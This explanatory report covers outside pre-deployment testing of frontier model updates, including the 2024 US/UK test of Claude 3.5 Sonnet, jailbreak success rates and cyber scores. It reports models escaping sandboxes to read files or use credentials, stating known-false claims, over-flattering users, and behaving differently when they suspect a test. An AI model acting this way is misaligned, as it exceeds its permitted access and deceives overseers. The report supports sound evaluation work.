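# Outside testing of frontier AI model updates before release

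## How frontier models are updated and who tests them from outside

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. These models run on computers that the developer controls, and customers use them over the internet, so the developer can change a model overnight without customers installing anything. In 2026 the leading companies update their models every few weeks. An update may make a model better at writing software, a skill that also helps it break into computer networks. An update may also weaken the protections that keep the model from helping with a biological weapon.

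Government institutes and independent organisations test some new versions of frontier models before the public gets them. An *outside tester* is an institute or organisation that tests a model it did not build. A *pre-deployment test* is any test done before public release, whoever runs it. Most outside testing depends on voluntary agreements, and some updates reach the public without it.

### What changes in an update

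A large language model is built around its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The product customers use also includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), filters that catch dangerous requests, tools such as web search, and settings such as reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. An *update* is any change to a model already on offer, whether the developer changes the weights or only the safeguards, tools, or settings around them.

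New weights come from further training. The developer saves copies of the model during training, each called a *checkpoint* (Anthropic's word is "snapshot"). Only one of many checkpoints is released to the public, and tests often involve several. A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports its own and others' tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company ran some of its biology tests on the final checkpoint and others on an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. New weights can change all of a model's abilities and habits at once. Nobody can yet determine the effect by examining the weights alone, so testers have to run the model and observe its behavior.

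A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together on June 9, 2026, have identical weights. Fable 5, the public version, has filters called classifiers that detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant filters, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on exploit development, the work of turning a software flaw into a working attack. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its filters kept redirecting them to that model. If Anthropic turned the filters off, every customer would have a much stronger hacking tool with no change to the weights.

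Some test results carry over between two products with the same weights. Anthropic reasoned in its launch post that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned (as free of deception and similar misbehaviour) as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. Results from testing the safeguards do not carry over.

Developers can also change a model's behavior by editing its system prompt. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely addressed this by editing the system prompt on its website and left retraining for future releases.

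Settings also affect how much a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, plots models' progress through a simulated 32-step network attack against the number of tokens, or short chunks of text, they use. In its chart, reproduced by the news site The Decoder, the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early, while those for the newest models climb steeply past a million tokens, so the same weights get further into the network when allowed more tokens. However, Fable 5 did best at running a simulated vending business on "high" effort rather than the maximum setting.

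Developers do not always tell customers about a change, or about how a safeguard affects their requests. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against helping other companies build frontier models, and at first it degraded the model's answers without notifying the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". The system card had described the safeguard from the start, but users could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Within two days, Anthropic changed the safeguard to send such requests to an Opus model and notify the user.

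### Version numbers in the Mythos family

A *point release* is an update that the developer sells as a new version of an existing model, such as a move from 5 to 5.1. Each developer uses its own numbering scale, and in the Mythos family the numbers poorly reflect the size of a change.

The family began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the jump in capabilities so large that it kept the model off general sale and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. About a month later, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint with the same name, so the update was not visible from the name alone. According to the results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the checkpoint solved "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control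 system, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

In June the family got a whole new number. Yet on exploit development Anthropic found Mythos 5 "only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview".

The step to 5.1 in September, though it looks tiny by comparison, produced what Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls "a new large language model", with two configurations and knowledge up to June 2026. On agentic coding benchmarks, where the model works through long programming tasks by itself, Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 at roughly half the cost per task. Some behaviour got worse. Compared with recent Claude models, Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to state claims it knew were false when it judged that they would do little harm.

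Version 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises better coding, reasoning and vision, up to 30% faster output, a lower price, and an optional fast mode that costs more. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the new model "moderately more capable than the old model".

These findings come from different tests, so they don't allow a direct comparison of the four updates. Still, the update that didn't change the model's name enabled it to complete a simulation that no earlier model had completed, while the update to a new whole version number brought a modest gain in a related skill. To measure a change properly, a tester has to run the new model on the same tasks as a *reference model*, which is an older or rival model used for comparison.

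### The outside testers

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce, and focuses on national security risks. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. Anthropic and OpenAI became the first partners in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)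 reports that a government spokesperson confirmed the two older partnerships continue on updated terms.

UK AISI is part of the British government's technology department. It too began as a "Safety" institute, in 2023, and changed that word to "Security" in 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers cyber skills, chemistry and biology, and autonomy, which includes simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself from one computer to another. The institute also tries to break safeguards. Its work on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered hacking ability, the strength of the cyber filters, alignment, and how well an overseer can monitor the model through its written reasoning.

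METR, a non-profit based in California, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can finish by themselves, and how close they come to automating AI research. It tested Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in studying scheming, where a model pursues its own aims and hides this from the people overseeing it.

Developers also bring in specialist firms for particular tests. Anthropic had a panel from the consultancy Deloitte check whether Mythos 5 could help with biological weapons.

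### The steps of a pre-deployment test

Testers follow much the same order, though the details differ. The descriptions of test methods below draw on NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an account of a joint US and UK test in 2024.

1. Access: the developer lets the tester send requests to the model, often before the final checkpoint exists. CAISI frequently receives versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous task reveals little about whether it could do it. The *access window* is the time between the tester's first working access and the release or reporting deadline.

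2. Elicitation: this is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools or further training. A tester who skimps on it will underrate the model. In the 2024 test, US staff gave Sonnet bioinformatics software, and its scores on research questions rose, at times above those of human experts.

3. Test runs: testers put questions to the model, and set it to work as an agent, with software tools and a task to complete within a maximum number of steps. Scientists probe it by hand in their own fields. Red teamers, who play the attacker, look for jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. One attempt at a hard task proves little (Cooling Tower defeated the newer Mythos checkpoint seven times out of ten), so testers repeat runs and put the reference models through the same tasks.

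4. Grading: another AI model usually marks the answers to set questions, and a person who knows the correct answers checks the marking. Open-ended work needs expert judges. In one of Anthropic's own exercises, graders estimated that plans which biologists produced in 16 hours with Mythos 5 would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. An estimate like that is softer than a pass or a fail.

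5. Report to the developer: the tester shares its findings before release, while the developer can still retrain the model, tighten a filter or delay.

6. Release decision: the developer makes it. Anthropic says that outside testers' input contributes to its risk assessments and its decision to launch.

7. Publication: the developer puts out a system card, often with a summary of the outside results, and the tester may publish its own account, sometimes weeks later. Other researchers can then examine the paperwork. For Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google, looking at how open and verifiable the reporting was. It did not test the models themselves.

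### What an outside test adds, and who can stop a release

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of both the 5 and 5.1 models itself, and outside testers provide a second check in some areas. They are independent, since they have no product to launch, and they may have knowledge that a company lacks. CAISI can call on government experts and classified information. UK AISI runs models from competing developers through the same simulations, so it could report that the newer Mythos checkpoint had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Testing in a different set-up can also reveal behaviour that the developer has to explain. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and published it.

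Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Three days after release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic understood the reason to be a newly discovered way around the safeguards, but said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Both accounts can be true, because testers who fail to find a universal jailbreak have not ruled out a narrower one.

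The order forced Anthropic to disable both models for every customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported that access would begin to return on July 1. The government had used its export-control powers, which are separate from the testing agreements, on models already on sale. Most outside testers have no comparable power and cannot block a release. NIST describes the agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements". A developer can also leave a tester out, as Anthropic reportedly did with UK AISI on Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model.

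A *trigger* is the rule that determines whether an update needs a new assessment or must be shared. Anthropic's scaling policy, its own framework for catastrophic risks, requires the company to publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Governments can also set triggers. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government can designate a model as a *covered frontier model* because of its cyber capabilities.

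*Coverage* is the share of releases that outside testers examined before release. A coverage figure means little unless it states how releases are counted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could count as one release or two, and the May checkpoint of Mythos Preview could be counted as a release or left out. *Standing access* is continuing access to a developer's models that isn't tied to any single release. It would let a tester examine such a checkpoint without anyone first deciding whether it counts as a release.

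## The 2024 joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded model with the same name on October 22. While presenting results in the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's head, Beth Barnes, asked Anthropic to fix its naming schemes. The testers called the two models "Sonnet 3.5 (old)" and "Sonnet 3.5 (new)", shortened here to old Sonnet and new Sonnet.

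Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the new Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, up from 33.4% for the old Sonnet. Price and speed stayed the same. The new version could also operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing, a feature Anthropic called computer use.

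The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI, and UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time they had shared results of parallel pre-deployment tests. They published their results on November 19, four weeks after the release. The models involved are now long out of date. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* ranks the upgraded model 157th of 248 on a general capability index, down from third of 80 at release. The test is still useful as history because the institutes published many of their scores task by task, so readers can check how well it measured the difference between two versions of one model.

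### How the institutes ran it

US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests and worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. Their technical report covers biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the upgraded model with the earlier version of Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, although several comparisons leave out o1-preview.

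Staff began with a practice set of tasks. They read the results by hand, looked for faults in the set-up that might be limiting the model's performance, and adjusted the prompts and tools before running the full set. In the agent tests, the model received a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. It reasoned in writing and proposed a command. The testers' software ran the command in an isolated virtual machine, added the output to the record, and sent everything back to the model for the next step.

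The institutes had tuned these agents mainly for the two Sonnets. They warned that this could produce arbitrary gaps, especially small ones, between models. The tuning probably matters less when comparing the old Sonnet with the new one than when comparing either with an OpenAI model.

Error bars in the report show one standard error on each side of a score. They mostly reflect how much the score might have changed with a different selection of tasks, and they are wider when there are fewer tasks. Because one standard error is a narrow margin, two scores can fall just outside each other's bars and still differ by chance.

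### Biology

Only US AISI's biology results are public, because UK AISI chose not to publish its own. US AISI tested the model on five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The 1,166 questions covered DNA and protein sequences (600), tables in research papers (244), figures (181), laboratory protocols (108) and molecular cloning (33). The human baseline came from answers that LAB-Bench had already collected from PhD-level experts.

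New Sonnet was clearly weaker than the human experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about level with them on tables, and slightly better on sequences. It outscored them on sequences only when it had bioinformatics software, and fell below them on the same 600 questions without it. US AISI supplied the software for sequences and cloning because the experts had also had tools, but it had no clear effect on cloning.

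US AISI published the category scores as charts without numerical values, so this report can't compare the old and new Sonnet numerically. NIST summarized the new Sonnet's performance as comparable to that of the reference models. The questions tested skills that any molecular biologist needs. They didn't cover knowledge of biological weapons, which US AISI said other evaluations would have to test.

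### Cyber skills, software and AI development

Both institutes measured hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 written privately and 15 from a public competition. Experts had rated each for difficulty, with levels including "technical non-expert", which suits someone like a software engineer with little security knowledge, and "apprentice", which suits a person with one to three years in the profession. US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from four professional-level competitions. In both sets, each model got ten attempts at every task, and the headline score, Pass@10, is the share of tasks it solved at least once.

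To test AI development skills, US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent must make a machine-learning model better or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100% means matching the best human result. Each model had five attempts per task. UK AISI used its own groups of similar tasks, called task families, covering software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. Its scores are average success rates for single attempts.

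| Test | Size | Old Sonnet | New Sonnet | Other reference models | Gap between Sonnets beyond the error bars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, any of 10 attempts (US) | 40 tasks | 35% | 32.5% | o1-preview 35% | No |
| Cybench, average attempt (US) | 40 tasks | 25.3% ± 6.4 | 26.5% ± 6.6 | o1-preview 25.8% ± 6.5, GPT-4o 19.0% ± 5.4 | No |
| Cyber, non-expert level (UK) | 29 tasks | 82% | 90% | GPT-4o 52% | No |
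| Cyber, apprentice level (UK) | 14 tasks | 29% | 36% | GPT-4o 0% | No |
| MLAgentBench (US) | 9 tasks | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 57.3% ± 7.3 | GPT-4o 22.5% ± 6.3 | No |
| Software engineering (UK) | 6 families, 1,200 samples | 64% | 66% | GPT-4o 48% | No figure printed |
| Machine learning (UK) | 2 families, 30 samples | 0% | 5% | GPT-4o 0% | No figure printed |
| General reasoning (UK) | 6 families, 595 samples | 29% | 47% | GPT-4o 35% | No figure printed |

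New Sonnet is ahead in seven of the eight rows, but in none of the five where the error can be worked out is the lead larger than the bars. The apprentice-level result, which the institutes listed among their key findings, comes down to five tasks solved against four. With 14 tasks, the institutes' formula gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap. On Cybench old Sonnet solved 14 challenges and new Sonnet 13, and one of old Sonnet's 14 was a challenge it cracked in a single attempt out of ten. (On MLAgentBench the text of the report gives the best reference score as 48%, while its table of results has 46.2%.)

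A few gaps on narrower sets of tasks do exceed the error bars. At non-expert level, new Sonnet solved 82% of UK AISI's 17 tasks on exploiting software flaws, against 59% for old Sonnet. On MLAgentBench, new Sonnet was well ahead in image classification (78.5% ± 3.4 against 40.4% ± 10.6) and on two other tasks, one with medical data and one with text. Old Sonnet was far ahead at making a language model run faster (46.9% ± 22.0 against 9.9% ± 6.8). Comparing two models on dozens of small subsets will produce some gaps of this size by chance.

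The largest difference in the table, 18 points in general reasoning, also needs careful reading. UK AISI gave each family equal weight in the average, however many samples it contained. About half of the 18 points come from one family of 30 samples, in which the model works out the profit from various activities. New Sonnet scored 87% on that family and old Sonnet 30%. Averaging also hid losses in software engineering, where new Sonnet's small lead combines gains in three families with losses in three.

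The tests were more informative about how far both models were from serious hacking. None of the four models solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. UK AISI's experts also gave new Sonnet hints on three tasks it had failed, to find out how much human help it needed. On one, it regularly found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the third when given more hints. On another, it could not write a working attack even after the experts supplied the strategy and part of the code. These sessions covered only three tasks, but they are better evidence of the model's usefulness to an attacker than a seven-point difference in an average.

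### Safeguards

The safeguard tests measured how well new Sonnet resisted jailbreaks. US AISI took requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities from HarmBench, a public collection. It had another AI model rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 (no help) to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of new Sonnet's answers got a 1. With each of the four jailbreaks tested, at least half got a 4 or 5.

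The grader was an unreleased helpful-only version of new Sonnet itself. US AISI staff checked it against 50 answers they had scored by hand. It gave the same score on 32 and came within one point on 47, and that agreement is close enough to support a finding this large.

UK AISI used part of HarmBench, 46 requests from a private set on criminal activity, and a set of harmful tasks for agents. Its main jailbreak was one it had developed against old Sonnet and did not adapt to the new version. On HarmBench, this jailbreak worked at the first attempt for 98.7% of requests to old Sonnet and 77.8% of requests to new Sonnet. Within five attempts, it worked on new Sonnet for 97.8%. On the agent tasks, a different jailbreak raised new Sonnet's compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%.

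The drop from 98.7% to 77.8% does not prove that safeguards became stronger, because a jailbreak usually works best on the model it was built for. Two other jailbreaks gave conflicting results. One succeeded at the first attempt on 25.0% of requests with old Sonnet and 35.7% with new Sonnet. The other, given twenty attempts, succeeded on 53% with old Sonnet and 19% with new Sonnet, though UK AISI called that result exploratory. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* shows a trade-off in ordinary use, without jailbreaks. New Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4%, but wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless prompts in the same dataset, down from 11.0%.

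UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes added that this matched earlier research on other public models, so the finding applied to the whole industry at the time as much as to this update.

### Limits the institutes stated

The institutes had what they called a limited period of access, but did not publish its length. They expected ordinary users, with more time, to find ways to draw out more of the model's capabilities and bypass its safeguards. They wrote that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions. NIST described the findings as preliminary.

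The institutes made only basic efforts to elicit the model's capabilities. UK AISI tried one agent design on its cyber tasks and did not specialise it for new Sonnet. Fixing two faults in that agent raised its performance, which suggested that further work would have raised it again. In the software tests, staff ran some tasks fewer times than planned and may have counted some technical failures as failures by the model. Across the tests, the institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what a well-funded user could do. On Cybench, though, more steps might not have helped much, since new Sonnet's success rate fell by less than one percent when US AISI cut the limit from 100 messages to 50.

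The tests also had gaps in scope. UK AISI did not test social engineering (tricking people into giving access), malicious code development, or knowledge of critical infrastructure, and few of its tasks went beyond apprentice level. Neither institute reported testing computer use, the most visible new feature of the release. Their agents worked with typed commands and files. Anthropic tested computer use itself and judged that its existing evaluations captured the risks, partly because the feature still worked poorly. The new Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks on a standard benchmark, compared with about 72% for people.

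The institutes cautioned against reading the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release, and wrote that an updated version might produce different findings.

### Whether the test changed the release

The public record does not show that the joint test led Anthropic to make any changes. US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings before the October 22 release, including the finding that known jailbreaks still worked. Their report does not mention any change Anthropic made in response. Anthropic's launch post has one sentence on the joint test, and its longer addendum names both institutes and METR as outside testers without giving their results.

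Anthropic published its conclusion, based on its own evaluations, that the upgraded Sonnet could stay under ASL-2, the second of its AI Safety Levels, which set stricter protections for more dangerous models. The upgrade had not met the condition in Anthropic's scaling policy that would have required a full evaluation. The company ran tests anyway and shared the model with both governments under a voluntary arrangement.

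Anthropic may have adjusted something without publishing it. The company said more about later tests. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes with findings that helped it strengthen the jailbreak defenses on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic has made no such statement about Sonnet.

METR's published results came too late to affect the launch. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists a report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated October 30, 2024, a week after the upgraded version came out, and one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 dated January 31, 2025.

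### The tests in June and December 2024

The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, was also tested by outside groups, but the public learned much less from that testing. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, UK AISI tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with US AISI under an agreement between the two governments. METR made a first exploration of how well the model worked autonomously. The addendum gives no scores from either. In the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Zach Stein-Perlman inferred that UK AISI had only very shallow access, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is a guess based on what Anthropic didn't say, but it is reasonable, since Anthropic described its techniques for getting around the model's refusals as internal. By October, US AISI at least had a version without refusals to use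 as a grader.

US AISI and UK AISI's second joint test covered o1, which OpenAI released on December 5, 2024. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published on December 18, covers the same domains as the Sonnet test except safeguards. This time, the National Security Agency and three other parts of the US government helped US AISI. o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges, including three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved, while the best reference model solved 35%. On the other tests, o1 mostly matched or trailed the reference models. For example, it solved 36% of UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, while the upgraded Sonnet solved 46%.

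The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) adapted their agents to help it recover from errors, and noted that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests. In one family of tasks built around faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. The tested version also lacked some of the protections planned for the public model.

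Because both Sonnets served as reference models for o1, the December test partly repeated the October comparison, but it did not reproduce several of the earlier differences. On Cybench the order reversed, and new Sonnet solved 14 challenges to old Sonnet's 13. In October UK AISI had named four hacking tasks that new Sonnet could complete and old Sonnet could not, but in December old Sonnet completed at least three of them. New Sonnet's success rate on a programming task that takes an expert about an hour rose from 20% to 60%. In the profit-calculation family, the gap between the versions shrank from 57 points to 30, and the error on old Sonnet's score alone was 26 points.

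Some of this movement comes from changes to the tasks and agents, and some from chance. The October test could have detected a large jump in dangerous ability, but it was too coarse to measure a moderate improvement.

The upgrade probably did bring a moderate improvement that tests could measure. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) ranks new Sonnet above old Sonnet on autonomy tasks. US AISI also separated the two versions more clearly when it repeated MLAgentBench with longer runs and ten attempts per task instead of five. Across the eight tasks in its results table, new Sonnet scored 48.6% ± 6.1 and old Sonnet 30.0% ± 7.0, a gap wider than the error bars. US AISI published these figures eight weeks after new Sonnet went on sale.

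## How much a point release can change

Two government institutes could not tell from their 2024 test whether the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at hacking than the old one. A developer might fairly ask why anyone should retest a model that differs so little from its predecessor. The usual case for skipping a retest is a *carry-over argument*, which relies on three premises to conclude that what testers found in the old model also holds for the new one.

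1. The update is close to a model that testers have already examined.
2. A small change to a model makes only a small difference to what it can do and how it behaves.
3. The earlier test was accurate, and the model did well enough on it that a small difference would not change the conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's current models, based partly on experience with earlier ones. But it also relies on a new alignment assessment, and it lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

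### Closeness to a tested model

It is easy to establish that an update is close to the previous model when the weights stay the same, but much harder when they change. No accepted measure exists of how much two models differ, so people go by the name, the developer's description and benchmark scores, and can disagree about the same update. Mowshowitz saw a moderate gain in Mythos 5.2, whereas METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose answers a tester can check. METR relied mainly on one AI research exercise, a constrained version of a public contest called the NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic.

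The premise is also somewhat circular. Benchmark scores are the best evidence that an update is close to its predecessor, and getting them requires testing the update. So where the weights have changed, the carry-over argument can justify a smaller test but not skipping it.

### Effects on hacking ability

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three recent OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. UK AISI built the network in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave it stronger security controls than the older simulation "The Last Ones", and did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes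 All 12 Tests* (2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Both are reasons not to expect the same success against a real company. UK AISI also disabled the cyber safeguards, but did so for all three models, so disabling them can't explain the gap between the models.

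The gap is between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, which is a full version change, not a point release. The range gives almost no information about the step from 6 to 6.2, because both models scored the maximum. Their success rates would look the same whether GPT-6.2 Astra was far better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra or no better. Repeated runs on one network also measure how reliably a model can break into that network, not how many others it could break into.

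The security company Irregular used a wider spread of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on CyScenarioBench, one of its test suites, rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, which includes finding unknown flaws in real systems, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier, called elite. (Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels need some caution.)

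So ability roughly doubled on one set of tests but went from complete failure to complete success on another. Long attacks can produce this effect because one failed step can end the attempt. In a simplified attack with 32 steps, each with the same chance of success and no second tries, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack 52% of the time, and at 99%, 72% of the time. An update that improves each step only slightly can therefore turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that usually works. Real models can retry and backtrack, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the second premise is unsafe for long tasks even when the underlying change is modest.

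The Last Ones also has 32 steps. UK AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, but the difference may be due to chance. If both checkpoints were equally able, a gap at least this wide would occur in about 37% of comparisons with ten runs each and nine successes in total. The average number of steps completed is a more sensitive measure than the number of complete attacks because it also counts progress in failed runs.

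### Changes in behaviour and safeguards

Updates can make a model safer. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to the November system card, as reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Applying the June finding for Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 would have overstated the problem more than twelvefold. The comparison spans two updates, 5.1 and 5.2, so it does not show which one caused the drop.

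Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test. Still, a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and a couple of dozen independent scenarios per version would usually be enough to detect it. Another recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a result of 3.3%, and Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 scenarios per model to distinguish that from 3.1%.

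Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the same release got better at finding software flaws. GPT-6 Astra also became better at hacking, but it refused more often too. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes don't cancel out, because a user who finds a working jailbreak gets help from a much stronger model.

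A net score can hide a change in a model's behavior. When asked factual questions without access to references, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic found that it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and that its net accuracy was slightly lower, though the difference was within the error bars. A tester who looked only at net accuracy would conclude that nothing had changed, but a user who relies on the model to decline rather than guess would be worse off.

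The September update from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 made little difference to the results of Anthropic's standard safety tests. Anthropic called the results "broadly comparable", with similar scores on child safety and mental health and a slight drop on election integrity that was within the margin of error. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better and surveillance worse. In most of these areas, the findings on Opus 5 would have applied well to Opus 5.5.

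Opus 5's test results would not have carried over to Opus 5.5 on hacking. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card, and three weeks later Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on all the cyber tests in its own. Unless the two sets of tests differ a great deal, Opus made a large jump in cyber ability in an update that barely changed its ordinary safety scores. The opposite also happens. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, then withdrew the update because it made the model too flattering.

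### The margin left by the earlier test

Even a small change matters if the old model was close to a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and Mythos 5.2 stayed below as well. Because Mythos 5 was already so close to the threshold, "not much has changed" is weak reassurance. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it.

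The measurements are also hard to compare over time. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce biology plans made with Mythos 5.2, and 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. The 15 days can't be read as a change from the 40 to 95 days estimated for Mythos 5 in June. That would mean Mythos had lost more than half of its usefulness to biologists in five months, and it is much more likely that the exercises involved different work or that the graders judged it differently.

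Some tests cannot reveal a margin. GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely on Zero Energy, so the test did not show how close it was to success. At the other end of the scale, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

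An earlier finding can also weaken for reasons unrelated to the update. When it released 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cyber evaluations, not to a new flaw in 5.1.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

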